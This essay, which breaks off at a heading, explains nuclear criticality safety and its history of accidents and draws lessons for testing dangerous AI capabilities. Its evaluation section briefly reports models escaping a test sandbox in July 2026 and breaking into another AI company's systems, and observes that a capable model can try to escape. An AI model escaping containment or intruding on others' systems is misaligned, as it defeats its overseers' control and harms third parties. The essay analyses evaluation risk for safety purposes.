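# Nuclear criticality safety and what it offers the testing of dangerous AI capabilities

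## Chain reactions, criticality and dangerous-capability tests

Nuclear criticality safety is the branch of nuclear engineering that prevents accidental chain reactions wherever people handle fissile material outside reactors, for example in fuel factories, reprocessing plants and laboratories. Fissile material, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, can sustain a chain reaction of splitting nuclei. If enough of it comes together in the wrong arrangement, the reaction starts by itself and gives off intense radiation. Engineers call this a criticality accident. It can kill a person standing within arm's reach, though it usually leaves the equipment intact and is nothing like the explosion of a nuclear weapon. To prevent such accidents, engineers have to know where the threshold for a chain reaction lies, and much of that knowledge comes from experiments that deliberately go up to it. Developers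 of artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because they too test new systems close to the point where they become dangerous.

### The multiplication factor

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus may split, or fission, releasing energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei. Others escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fissions in one generation of the chain divided by the number in the generation before. When k is below 1, the system is subcritical and the reaction dies out. When k equals 1, it is critical and the reaction sustains itself. When k is above 1, it is supercritical and the reaction grows.

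*Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy (DOE) training text, follows 1,000 neutrons through one generation in a reactor where k is exactly 1. A few cause fissions while still moving fast, which brings the total to 1,040. Of these, 140 leak out of the core, 180 are absorbed by nuclei while slowing down, 100 leak out after slowing down, and 125 are absorbed by materials other than fuel. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the resulting fissions release 1,000 new neutrons. More than half of the neutrons in each generation are lost, so a modest change in any one loss is enough to move k away from 1.

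If k stays constant, the number of neutrons after n generations is the starting number multiplied by k to the power n. In DOE's example, 1,000 neutrons with k at 1.002 become 1,105 after 50 generations, an increase that does not look alarming. The table applies the same formula to more generations and adds a system equally far below the critical point.

| Generations | k = 0.998 | k = 1 | k = 1.002 |
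|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 905 | 1,000 | 1,105 |
| 500 | 368 | 1,000 | 2,716 |
| 1,000 | 135 | 1,000 | 7,374 |
| 5,000 | fewer than 1 | 1,000 | about 21.8 million |

After 5,000 generations, a difference of four parts in a thousand in the multiplication factor can separate a reaction that has died out from one that has grown more than twenty-thousandfold. The danger depends on how long those generations take.

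### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission are prompt, meaning they emerge at once. The rest, 0.65 percent for uranium-235, are delayed neutrons. They emerge when certain fragments of the split nuclei decay, on average 12.5 seconds after the fission.

This small share of delayed neutrons greatly slows the reaction. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) assumes a reactor in which a prompt generation lasts 0.00005 seconds and calculates the average generation time for both kinds of neutron as 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.0813 seconds. That is some 1,600 times as long as a prompt generation. At k = 1.002, the sevenfold growth over 1,000 generations would take roughly 80 seconds using this average, rather than a twentieth of a second on prompt neutrons alone, which gives an operator time to act.

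Power rises slowly only while the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons. Once k reaches about 1.0065 in uranium-235, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. The system is then prompt critical, and its power can rise at the pace set by the prompt neutrons. In a reactor in this state, power could rise by several thousand percent in under a second, according to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993). In its training material, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, considers a system with k about 0.012 above critical and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second. It calculates that without delayed neutrons the power would grow 7.4-fold in a hundredth of a second and nearly 500-million-fold in a tenth, before anyone could respond to an alarm.

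In practice the material itself cuts the growth short. Fission heats it, it expands or (in a liquid) fills with bubbles, more neutrons escape, and k falls. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), the standard history of such events, describes the usual pattern in solutions as a sharp first spike followed by weaker ones every 10 to 20 seconds. It adds that a solution that reaches 90 percent of the excess needed for prompt criticality behaves much like one that reaches 110 percent, so the behaviour changes increasingly steeply around the prompt-critical point but does not jump there. The distinction matters little to a person beside the vessel, because the first spike delivers its dose before anyone can move, and the range of k in which human reactions could make a difference is less than one percent wide.

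### What moves a system towards criticality

Safety therefore depends on keeping k well below 1 from the start. IAEA's *Criticality safety in the handling of fissile material* (2022) lists the properties that determine k, including mass, geometry, concentration, density and the presence of materials that slow, absorb or reflect neutrons. Most of these can be understood as changes to the neutron gains and losses that DOE describes.

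Mass and shape affect how many neutrons escape. In a larger lump, neutrons have further to travel before they reach the surface, so more of them hit a nucleus on the way. A sphere loses the fewest neutrons because it has the least surface for its volume. The same material in a thin slab or a narrow column loses many more. Plant designers therefore use vessels too narrow or thin for their intended contents to become critical, an approach called favourable geometry. Concentration matters because a neutron in a concentrated solution meets more fissile nuclei before it escapes. It can change even when the amount of material in a plant stays the same, for instance when solids settle at the bottom of a tank.

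The hydrogen in water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so an amount of uranium that is safely subcritical when dry may not be when wet. Beyond a certain point, more water lowers k by spreading the uranium out and absorbing neutrons. Water around a vessel scatters escaping neutrons back in, as do steel, concrete and beryllium. The human body is mostly water, so a worker who leans over a vessel also reflects neutrons and raises its k.

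Neighbouring vessels also exchange neutrons, so two containers that are each subcritical can form a critical system if they stand close enough together. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that this holds even for vessels of favourable geometry, given enough of them. A material therefore has no single critical mass. An engineer who sets a mass limit has to assume something about the shape, the water and the surroundings, and the limit is reliable only if those assumptions hold.

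Engineers keep the properties within bounds with controls. DOE (2007), a standard for safety evaluations, uses this term for both equipment and rules. An engineered control is a safeguard built into equipment. It is passive if it needs no action to work, like the shape of a tank, and active if a device must operate, like a valve that closes. An administrative control depends on people following a rule, label, limit or procedure. Plants combine controls under the double contingency principle, which requires that at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes occur before an accident is possible.

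In 1953, the Mayak plant in the Soviet Union had both passive engineered controls and procedural ones. Cadmium plates, which absorb neutrons, stood between seven vessels for plutonium solution. The plant's procedures also required staff to keep three of the seven vessels empty and put no more than 500 grams of plutonium in any vessel. McLaughlin and colleagues recount that by 15 March, staff had filled two of the three and were ignoring the mass limit, and that the plant's log showed both violations. That day, two operators transferred the contents of those two vessels to another in the corridor, where the solution went critical.

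### Reactors, critical experiments and process plants

Whether fissile material should go critical depends on the setting. A power reactor normally runs at k = 1. A critical experiment brings fissile material close to or up to criticality to measure the threshold. In a process plant, which dissolves, purifies, shapes or stores the material, any criticality is an accident.

McLaughlin and colleagues sort their 60 accidents along this line, with 22 in process plants and 38 in critical experiments or research reactors. Staff at experiments are usually experts in the physics, and they bring an assembly to the threshold of criticality from behind shielding or from a distance. Plant operators are usually not experts and may work within arm's reach of vessels that could go critical, with only the controls to protect them.

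Criticality safety mainly concerns plants that handle fissionable material. The basic American standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Safety in Operations with Fissionable Material Outside Reactors* (2014), exempts the assembly of material under controlled conditions, "such as in critical experiments". The IAEA guide covers fuel production, used-fuel handling, and research facilities. It calls for an adequate subcritical margin, which is the distance kept between permitted operation and the estimated critical point. The margin has to hold in normal operation and under credible abnormal conditions, which are departures that could reasonably happen, such as a leak or an overfilled tank.

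Yet plant designers need the experiments, because without measurements they can only guess how much margin is enough. Paxton recalls in *Early History of Criticality Safety* that engineers designed the American wartime plants without any guidance on criticality, because experiments could not begin until there was enriched uranium and plutonium to test.

Experimenters can locate the critical point without reaching it. A subcritical assembly with a neutron source inside settles at a steady neutron level, equal to the strength of the source multiplied by 1/(1 − k). The multiplier is 2.5 at k = 0.6 and 71 at k = 0.986. Because it grows without limit as the assembly nears criticality, experimenters plot its inverse, which falls to zero and is much easier to extrapolate. DOE's 1993 handbook gives an example in which operators withdraw a control rod, a neutron absorber, from a reactor in steps of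 two inches. The detector shows 50 counts per second at the start, 120 at eight inches and 500 at twelve. The initial count rate divided by the current one therefore falls from 1 to 0.417 to 0.1. A line through these points reaches zero at about thirteen inches, which tells the operators where the reactor will become critical while it is still subcritical.

The method works as long as the experimenters take each step as intended. They still made mistakes, and the harm then depended on how far they were from the assembly. In his foreword to the accident review, Paxton recalls accidental bursts during critical experiments at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The operators were a quarter of a mile from the assembly, and none of the bursts had any consequences.

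### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone produce a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), separates this from whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if a criminal uses it. The evaluator tries to determine how much closer the model brings a particular person or group, or the model itself, to a particular harm, compared with the tools they already have.

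How much AI models appear to help non-experts depends heavily on what the test measures. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that access to models had no significant effect on whether they could complete the multi-stage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but there is a real gap between writing a protocol and carrying it out.

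Developers and regulators base decisions on such results by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. CSIS uses "gate" for something slightly different, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. Nobody knows exactly where that point is, so whoever sets a threshold chooses a level that they hope falls below it.

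To see a model's full ability, evaluators often switch off its safeguards and give it good tools and plenty of time. A model on public sale has normally been trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate filters may block what gets through. If the model fails a test with these safeguards on, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and have refused. The difference is essential to decisions about thresholds, because users find wordings that get round refusals, and a thief who copied the model could train them away. Even with the safeguards off, evaluators may underestimate the model's ability, since CSIS notes that performance varies a great deal with prompts, tools, time and the skill of the user.

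This practice is risky because the safeguards that interfere with the measurement are also the ones that would limit the damage if something went wrong. Without them, most of the protection depends on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the test runs. The danger is greatest in cybersecurity, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test has carried out the act under study, and only the sandbox makes the target harmless. A written laboratory protocol, by contrast, harms nobody until someone acts on it. In July 2026 a sandbox failed when models in an internal test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out and broke into another AI company's systems. CSIS now argues that tests should not reproduce real networks and crises perfectly, which is sensible, though a less realistic test also reveals less about the real danger.

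Testing near a threshold can thus cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since the 1940s, with some success. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) dates the last criticality accident in the United States to 1978 and the last reported anywhere to 1999. It credits written standards, sturdier designs and the open sharing of lessons, among other things. It is an open question which of the engineers' practices could carry over to evaluating AI systems, because a capable model, unlike a vessel of uranium solution, can try to escape.

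## The Los Alamos hand experiments of 1945 and 1946

At the end of the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos brought plutonium close to criticality by hand. They took a plutonium sphere slightly too small to go critical by itself and surrounded it, piece by piece, with material that reflected escaping neutrons back into it. They used neutron counters beside the assembly to judge how close it was to criticality. Harry Daghlian had an accident with one such sphere on 21 August 1945, and Louis Slotin had another with the same sphere on 21 May 1946. Both men died within weeks. Los Alamos then stopped assembling critical systems by hand and moved its operators a quarter of a mile away from the assemblies.

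### Why the physicists worked by hand

The experiments were part of the basic study of how metallic plutonium fissions. Hempelmann, Lushbaugh and Voelz (1979) explain in *What Has Happened to the Survivors of the Early Los Alamos Nuclear Accidents?* that the physicists fully understood the danger but had no remote-control mechanism they trusted. They feared that such a mechanism could fail and cause a small but serious nuclear explosion, whereas a meticulous operator could do the work with very little radiation exposure, even standing next to the assembly. Hundreds of experiments went as they hoped, which was good evidence that a careful operator seldom slipped but did not show that the operator would survive a slip.

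The laboratory had already used some protection in another experiment. In early 1945, Otto Frisch's "Dragon" machine dropped a piece of uranium through a larger one, making the two prompt critical for about a thousandth of a second. Malenfant's *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (1996) says the crew released the piece with a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks. Two of the bursts were larger than planned. The crew received doses of about 25 rad, with no long-term effects, according to Malenfant's later slides, *Criticality Safety*. He lists Daghlian and Slotin among the participants, so both men had reason to know that a burst could exceed the forecast.

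### The accident of 21 August 1945

Daghlian's experiment used tungsten carbide bricks as the reflector. Two similar experiments had gone well that day, and the next was due the following morning. Hempelmann and colleagues report that Daghlian began it at 9:55 that evening instead. The only other person in the room was a military guard, who sat ten or twelve feet away with his back to the assembly, reading a newspaper.

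As Daghlian moved the last brick over the stack, he noticed from the counters that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He drew back his hand, and the 4.4-kilogram brick slipped and fell onto the centre of the stack. A blue glow lit up the guard's newspaper. Daghlian immediately pushed the brick off and took apart some of the stack, staying near it for at least ten minutes by his own estimate. When he reached the hospital half an hour after the accident, his hands were swollen and numb. He died 24 days after the accident according to Hempelmann and colleagues, or 28 according to McLaughlin and colleagues.

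Published doses vary too, partly because of the units. A rad measures the energy tissue absorbs, while a rem also accounts for the greater biological harm neutrons do. Hempelmann and colleagues put Daghlian's dose at 200 rad from neutrons and 110 rad from gamma rays, and the guard's at about 8 rad in total. McLaughlin and colleagues give 510 rem for Daghlian and roughly 50 rem for the guard.

According to Malenfant, the laboratory forbade anyone to do hazardous experiments alone after the accident. Neither he nor Hempelmann and colleagues mention Daghlian breaking any earlier rule, though he had clearly departed from the schedule. A colleague might have objected to the late start, but could hardly have caught the falling brick. The new rule also did not end manual work on assemblies. Paxton (1978) recalls in *Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* that staff kept manipulating urgently needed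 assemblies by hand.

### The accident of 21 May 1946

Nine months later, Slotin was about to leave for the atomic tests at Bikini, and his colleague Graves was to take over his experiments. Raemer Schreiber, a physicist doing other work in the laboratory that afternoon, described what followed in a memo a week later, which Malenfant reproduces. Graves asked Slotin to demonstrate a critical assembly. Slotin said he did not have the right materials, then remembered that the plutonium was there and offered to do it "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it was going to be that quick. Nobody had planned the experiment, and six people besides Slotin and Graves were in the room.

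This time the reflector was made of beryllium shells. Slotin held the upper shell over the sphere with his left thumb in a hole at the top. One edge of the shell touched the lower half of the reflector, and the opposite edge rested on the tip of a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped and the shell dropped into place. Schreiber, about fifteen feet away, saw a blue flash and felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the shell off, which ended the reaction. McLaughlin and colleagues judge that he probably did this within half a second. Slotin died nine days later.

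Neutrons make some of the sodium in a person's blood radioactive, so the dose can be estimated from a blood sample. Hankins and Hansen (1968), in *Revised Dose Estimates for the Criticality Excursion at Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory*, used blood measurements from 1946 to recalculate each person's dose. The table gives their totals for the seven people whose positions they could estimate reasonably well.

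| Distance from the assembly | Estimated dose |
|---|---|
| 0.4 m (Slotin) | 1,100 rad |
| 1 m | 183 rad |
| 1.5 m | 85 rad |
| 1.8 m | 56 rad |
| 2.4 m | 22 rad |
| 5 m (two people) | 9.7 and 7.6 rad |

The eighth person received between 9 and 22 rad, depending on where he stood. McLaughlin and colleagues list higher figures in rem, from 2,100 for Slotin down to 37. On either set of figures, a few steps separated a fatal dose from one without obvious immediate effects. The doses in the table fall roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the distance. By the same rule, someone a quarter of a mile away would have received about a thousandth of a rad, before allowing for absorption by the air.

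Eight people survived the two accidents. Hempelmann and colleagues could follow only six for more than ten years, because one refused and another died in combat in Korea. The guard from the 1945 accident died of acute leukaemia at 62, as did a man from the 1946 accident at 42. The physicist who had stood a metre from the assembly died of a heart attack at 54, and a technician died at 83 after severe anaemia. The other two were in excellent health in 1978. Hempelmann and colleagues thought radiation had probably caused both leukaemias, though the guard's brother had also died of the disease. They warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

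### A barrier that failed towards danger

In both accidents, a person's grip was the last thing that kept the assembly from going critical. When the grip failed, gravity pulled the loose part towards the plutonium, where it reflected more neutrons. If the operator had been raising the part from below, the same slip would have moved it away from the plutonium. Malenfant therefore recommends at least two independent safety mechanisms, an application of the double contingency principle, built so that any failure leaves the system safe. Gravity or a cocked spring can then separate the parts, which Slotin had to do by hand.

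It is unclear whether Slotin had a second barrier in place. Schreiber wrote that Slotin had provided wedges to stop the shell from dropping, and that they failed. Hempelmann and colleagues write that Slotin began with the shell on inch-thick spacers and removed them before he used the screwdriver. Schreiber's memo is much earlier, but he admitted that he had not been watching closely. The accident fits the later account better, because inch-thick spacers should have held the shell up if they had still been there.

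An alarm would not have helped, and Schreiber judged that the neutrons multiplied too fast for any safety device he had seen at Los Alamos to stop the reaction. Slotin stopped it by reflex, too late to save himself but perhaps in time to spare the others larger doses. This was the best argument for having a person at the assembly, and Schreiber took it seriously. He wrote that remote control would have removed the danger from this particular burst, but that Slotin had served as a fast-acting safety device, and without one the burst might have become a real explosion.

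### Warnings, rules and later legend

The best-known warning, that Slotin would be "dead within a year" if he carried on, comes from much later accounts. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) and The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) both attribute it to the physicist Enrico Fermi. Fermi may well have said it, but Schreiber, Hempelmann and colleagues, and Malenfant do not mention it in their accounts of the accident.

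Smithsonian Magazine's *After WWII, Scientists Conducted Deadly Tests With an Unexploded Nuclear Bomb Core* applies Richard Feynman's famous phrase about tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon to the experiments that killed Daghlian and Slotin. But according to Malenfant, Feynman was talking about Frisch's proposal for a machine that dropped one piece of uranium through another, and the machine came to be called the Dragon because of his remark.

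Schreiber wrote of the 1946 accident that Slotin and the others had "nominally complied with" the existing rules. The monitors were running, and Slotin was not alone. Several of the people present knew enough about critical assemblies to object, but none did. Schreiber counted himself among them and argued that they shared the responsibility equally. He was therefore defending both himself and a dying colleague, but also admitting fault.

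Malenfant, writing fifty years later, is harsher. He describes an impromptu experiment in a cluttered room, with people present who had no part in it, and sees a "cavalier disregard" for all but the most basic precautions. He also blames management for failing to require effective controls after the earlier accidents. These judgments are compatible with Schreiber's account, since the rules allowed most of what Malenfant condemns. If anything, the ban on working alone had made it natural to have other people in the room, and they were irradiated too.

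### A quarter of a mile

Darol Froman, the laboratory's deputy director, suspended all hand assembly until there was a place to do it by remote control. Paxton writes that the accident "outlawed hand operation". The laboratory chose Pajarito Canyon, the site of Slotin's accident, partly because it was remote. It hurried to put up an assembly building there, known as the Kiva, a quarter of a mile from its control room. During remote operation, an exclusion area kept everyone at least that far from the Kiva. Malenfant's *Lest We Forget*, a letter to a local newspaper, dates the first remote experiment to 13 April 1947.

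Schreiber also made recommendations in his memo, after observing that a new set of rules "will not prevent more accidents". He wanted physicists to plan each new assembly well in advance and send the plan to several responsible people, any of whom could veto it. At least one observer should attend to stop anything they considered hazardous. Remote equipment should include devices guaranteed to stop the reaction as fast as possible, which addressed his worry about removing the operator. He also proposed that anyone who stopped being nervous about the work should move to another job. Malenfant writes in his letter that crews at Pajarito gained a third member who only watched for errors, and that Schreiber's recommendations are still the basis of procedures for critical experiments.

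People at the site kept making mistakes. In his foreword to the review by McLaughlin and colleagues, Paxton recalls harmless bursts, during the first of which the person at the controls exclaimed "a disaster!" Paxton adds that the staff should have avoided the errors behind these bursts even though they did no harm.

One such error occurred on 18 April 1952, when the crew was building up an assembly from uranium plates. Two people independently miscalculated how many plates they could safely bring together. The operating rules required a graph of the inverse neutron multiplication, but nobody had drawn it. McLaughlin and colleagues point out that the graph would have clearly shown that the next assembly was too large. The crew brought the assembly's two halves together by remote control and set off a burst with about five times as many fissions as the one that killed Slotin. An automatic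 device separated the halves, and nobody received any radiation.

The year before, a safety device had caused an accident. On 1 February 1951, a crew finished measuring how close two pieces of uranium could come under water before they went critical, and triggered the emergency shutdown. The mechanism pulled one piece up through the water so quickly that the flow swung it towards the other, and the pair became prompt critical. The burst produced about thirty times as many fissions as Slotin's. Distance protected the operators, who again received no dose, and staff were back in the area two days later. More care at the controls would not have helped, because the crew had measured correctly and then taken what should have been the safest possible action. They didn't know about the mistake in the design that caused the accident.

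The explosion the physicists had feared did not happen either. In February 1957, an accidental burst at Los Alamos wrecked Lady Godiva, a uranium assembly the laboratory used to produce short pulses of radiation. The burst produced about forty times as many fissions as Slotin's accident and released as much energy as 1.7 pounds of high explosive. Almost all of that energy became heat, and McLaughlin and colleagues calculate that the part available to do mechanical damage was equivalent to 0.024 pounds. Other types of assembly could behave differently. Geer, Koontz and colleagues nonetheless concluded in *Safety Analysis for the Los Alamos Critical-Assembly Facility* that distance, with shielding in some cases, would protect staff against an extreme accident of 10<sup>19</sup> fissions, more than three thousand times the number in Slotin's.

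Paxton counts eight occasions in the three decades to 1978 when a remotely controlled assembly went further past the prompt-critical point than its operators intended. Two of them involved Lady Godiva. During that period, his group worked for 25 years without a disabling injury.

Remote control protects people only while they stay away from the machine. In March 1963, two men at Sarov, a Soviet weapons laboratory, were adjusting the lifting mechanism of a machine that crews normally closed from behind concrete shielding. They had violated operating procedures by leaving the plutonium assembly in place and using unauthorised attachments. The assembly closed while they stood beside it. The automatic shutdown did not trigger because its detectors were switched off or not working. McLaughlin and colleagues put the doses at about 370 and 550 rem. Both men developed radiation sickness but survived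 for decades.

### Measurements for ordinary work

The laboratory continued critical experiments despite these risks because people who handled plutonium and enriched uranium needed the results. The first work at the Kiva was a series of subcritical measurements to guide the handling, storage and transport of weapon parts. Paxton explains that safety restrictions would have been impractical without these measurements. In his recommendations, Malenfant insists that analysis must not replace experiments, because a calculation can be no more accurate than its assumptions and only a measurement can show whether those are right.

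Some experiments dealt with conditions in process plants. In 1951, experimenters at Hanford, the American plutonium production site, were measuring the critical mass of plutonium solution at different concentrations and in containers of different shapes. On 16 November, with the test vessel 93 percent full, they withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps by remote control, without waiting long enough between steps. The solution went supercritical and forced some of the plutonium out through the seals. The burst injured nobody but contaminated the test area. The site later abandoned the building because of a fire that broke out before the clean-up was finished.

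Paxton writes that his group's work with critical systems made it a source of advice on chemical processing, fabrication, storage and transport, first for Los Alamos and then more widely. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, experimenters knew the risks at first hand and saw that plant operators needed formal guidance. They took the initiative and, with specialists from the plants, wrote the *Nuclear Safety Guide*, first published in 1957. Many of the experimenters later helped draft the national standards.

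## The Wood River Junction accident of 1964

In March 1964 the United Nuclear Corporation opened a small plant at Wood River Junction, Rhode Island, to recover highly enriched uranium from fuel production scrap. Its safety rules followed the *Nuclear Safety Guide* and similar publications. On 24 July an operator, Robert Peabody, poured a bottle of concentrated uranium solution into a wide tank, apparently mistaking it for a dilute liquid that he had often washed there. The solution went critical. Peabody, a father of nine according to Yankee Magazine's *Incident at Wood River Junction* (1994), died 49 hours later. Unlike the crews at Pajarito Canyon, he had no distance or shielding to protect him, only limits on what went into each vessel.

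### From narrow bottles to a wide tank

*Nuclear Incident at United Nuclear Corporation* (Allison, Shapiro and colleagues, 1964), the company's own report on the accident, quotes the plant's operating procedures, which listed containers and amounts that operators could treat as safe. The list included a cylinder five inches in diameter and a mass of up to 350 grams of uranium. Much of the plant's solution was kept in plastic bottles of that diameter, which were about four feet tall and held 11 litres each.

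One step in the process used trichloroethane (TCE), an organic liquid, to clean the uranium solution. The designers expected a charge of TCE to last at least six months, but it picked up so much uranium that it lasted about a week. Staff had to wash the uranium out before they could throw the TCE away. To do this, they shook it by hand with sodium carbonate solution in an 11-litre bottle. A full bottle weighed 30 to 40 pounds. An operator usually laid it across his shoulders and rocked it, according to *Report of the AEC Technical Review Committee* (Bills, Doan and colleagues, 1964). Their committee, which included Paxton, reviewed the accident for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that had licensed the plant.

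In July the used TCE began to pile up. On the 16th an operator asked his supervisor whether he could wash it in the tank where staff prepared the sodium carbonate solution. The tank was 18 inches wide and had an electric stirrer. The supervisor recognised the danger and allowed it only for TCE with no more than 800 parts per million of uranium. He analysed samples from five bottles himself and chose one with about 750. At 800 parts per million, a full bottle contains roughly 11 grams of uranium, far too little to go critical in any tank, so the wash was safe as long as the operator was right about what was in the bottle.

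The operator passed the method on to Peabody, who worked another shift, and over the next week the two men washed ten to twelve bottles each. Allison and colleagues write that a second supervisor was indignant when he heard of it, but came to accept that the controls were adequate. The third supervisor and the plant superintendent never heard of it. The third supervisor had designed equipment of favourable geometry for this job, which was already at the plant but had not been installed.

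The company had told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in its licence application that no uranium would enter the carbonate tank. The supervisor who allowed uranium into the tank did not realise that the licence ruled this out, according to the AEC's *Compliance Investigation Report* (1964). A specialist might have told him, but the manager responsible for criticality safety worked in Missouri and had not visited since the plant started up. None of the operators had handled nuclear material before they came to Wood River Junction.

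### Bottle Y

On 23 July staff took apart a blocked evaporator and found it plugged with crystals of uranyl nitrate, a uranium salt. They dissolved the crystals with steam and drained the solution into 11-litre bottles identical to those for used TCE. One, Bottle Y, contained about 250 times as much uranium as a bottle of TCE at the 800 limit. The bottle was a safe container for the solution, though the plant had never stored such concentrated solution in these bottles. The operator who filled it labelled it "Bottle Y, concentrated liquor from evaporator" and put yellow posts and a rope around it.

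At about six the next evening, Peabody asked his supervisor whether he should wash some TCE, and the supervisor said there was no need. Peabody nevertheless wheeled Bottle Y to the stairs, carried it up to the third floor and began pouring it into the carbonate tank, which already held 41 litres of liquid. When the bottle was nearly empty, the solution went critical. There was a flash, and about a fifth of the liquid shot out of the tank, some of it as far as the ceiling. Peabody fell, got up and ran out of the building.

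McLaughlin and colleagues report that the tank held 2,820 grams of uranium in 51 litres of solution. They estimate that the burst produced about 10<sup>17</sup> fissions, more than thirty times as many as in Slotin's accident. They put Peabody's dose at about 10,000 rad, while Bills and colleagues estimated 8,000 rem and the company's first figure was 2,000 to 4,800 rad. Even the lowest of these figures is well above Slotin's dose.

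It is still unclear why Peabody took that bottle. He told his supervisor that he thought he had poured TCE. He also said that he had needed an empty bottle, found none, and decided to empty one by washing its contents. But he must have moved the posts and rope to reach Bottle Y, and Bills and colleagues could not reconcile this with his account.

Several things made the mistake easier. The bottles looked the same and, because the two liquids were about equally dense, weighed about the same. Solvent on the outside of the bottles had loosened every adhesive label the staff tried, so they fastened tags with rubber bands, but the tags came off easily too. Shortly before the accident, Peabody had complained that some bottles were mislabelled. To save tags, operators crossed out old entries and wrote new ones underneath. One operator told the Atomic Energy Commission's inspectors that he had written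 the tag on Bottle Y for a different liquid earlier that week. The final entry was correct, but Peabody may also have seen the old one, if he looked at the tag at all. Investigators found the tag on the floor by the empty cart, so it may have fallen off before he climbed the stairs.

### The second burst

About an hour and a half later, the superintendent and the shift supervisor went back in to drain the tank into small bottles, so that no further chain reaction could start. The superintendent lifted Peabody's bottle out of the tank and switched off the stirrer. Then he walked past the supervisor, who had waited at the door, and led the way downstairs.

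The stirrer had been keeping the solution subcritical by drawing it into a whirlpool and filling it with small bubbles, both of which let more neutrons escape. When the stirrer stopped, the liquid settled into a more compact shape and went critical again. Neither man noticed the second burst. The alarm was still sounding from the first, and the inspectors pointed out that it could not register another while the radiation stayed above its trigger level. Evidence of the second burst came later, from the men's estimated doses and from silver coins in the superintendent's pocket, which neutrons had made radioactive. McLaughlin and colleagues give doses of about 100 rad for the supervisor and 60 for the superintendent. The superintendent had gone closer to the tank, but he was probably further down the stairs when the burst came.

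The company's investigators at first thought the tank had stayed critical at low power since the first burst. Bills and colleagues doubted this because the two men had handled the solution and found it was not warm. The inspectors also considered whether the superintendent's own body had reflected enough neutrons to restart the reaction when he reached for the bottle. The stirrer explanation fits the doses better, since it allows the superintendent a few seconds to get away, but the committee did not regard the matter as settled.

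Draining the tank into small bottles was a sensible aim, but nobody had worked out what switching off the stirrer would do, and the radiation meters the two men had borrowed from state civil-defence officials did not detect neutrons. Bills and colleagues recommended that, unless a life is at stake, staff leave a system alone after an accident until competent people have reviewed it and made a plan.

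### Why the width of the vessel mattered

The solution was subcritical in the bottle at 256 grams of uranium per litre, but it went critical in the tank at about 55. Although Peabody diluted it nearly fivefold as he poured, the change of shape outweighed the dilution.

In a column five inches across, every neutron starts within two and a half inches of the side wall. A taller column contains more uranium, but its wall area grows in proportion, so the share of neutrons that escapes hardly changes. An operator can therefore safely fill such a vessel to the top without weighing anything. In the 18-inch tank, the solution formed a pool about half as deep as it was wide, and a smaller share of neutrons escaped.

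For each accident, McLaughlin and colleagues estimate how many times as much fissile material the solution needed to go critical in its actual shape as it would have needed in a sphere. The factor was only about 1.2 for the pool at Wood River Junction. It was about 25 for a 1959 accident at a reprocessing plant in Idaho, where solution spread in a shallow layer along the bottom of a tank nearly nine feet across. That layer still went critical because there was so much solution, so a shallow layer is safe only if something limits its depth.

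### Mass limits and double batches

A mass limit keeps the amount of uranium small enough that no shape will make it critical under the conditions the engineer has assumed, so operators can use a wide vessel. Bottle Y contained about eight times the plant's 350-gram limit. That did not matter while the solution stayed in a narrow bottle, because limiting either mass or shape was enough by itself. Once Peabody poured the solution into the tank, it met neither limit.

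Operators cannot see how much uranium is dissolved in a tank, so they have to rely on weights, laboratory results and records. They can easily make the mistake of adding a batch to a vessel that already contains one. Engineers therefore set the batch limit below half of the smallest mass that could go critical, so that two batches together are still subcritical.

In 1960 a recovery line at the Soviet Mayak plant depended entirely on such a limit, 400 grams of plutonium per batch. The first vessel held 660 grams after the third delivery of waste solution and 682 after the fourth. A production engineer altered the log to show 400, then added more plutonium further down the line. The vessel that went critical held roughly 890 grams, little more than two full batches, so the limit had left almost no room for a double batch. The operator had just gone to report an intermittent alarm, which may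 have saved his life. The plant replaced the vessel with one of favourable geometry.

A double-batch allowance does not cover every error. At the Siberian Chemical Combine in January 1963, a supervisor copied a laboratory result as 18 grams of uranium per kilogram when it was 180. An operator then loaded 1,260 grams into a vessel, believing it was 126, and nothing happened. When he asked for a check on the solution, the laboratory gave him the result for a different vessel, whose solution was ten times more dilute, so the check seemed to confirm the wrong figure. The next supervisor reused the solution to dissolve a second batch, whose paperwork had the same error. The two batches together contained 2,520 grams, when two correct batches would have contained about 250. The solution stayed subcritical in the dissolving vessel but went critical when staff transferred it to a wider one.

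### Absorbing the neutrons

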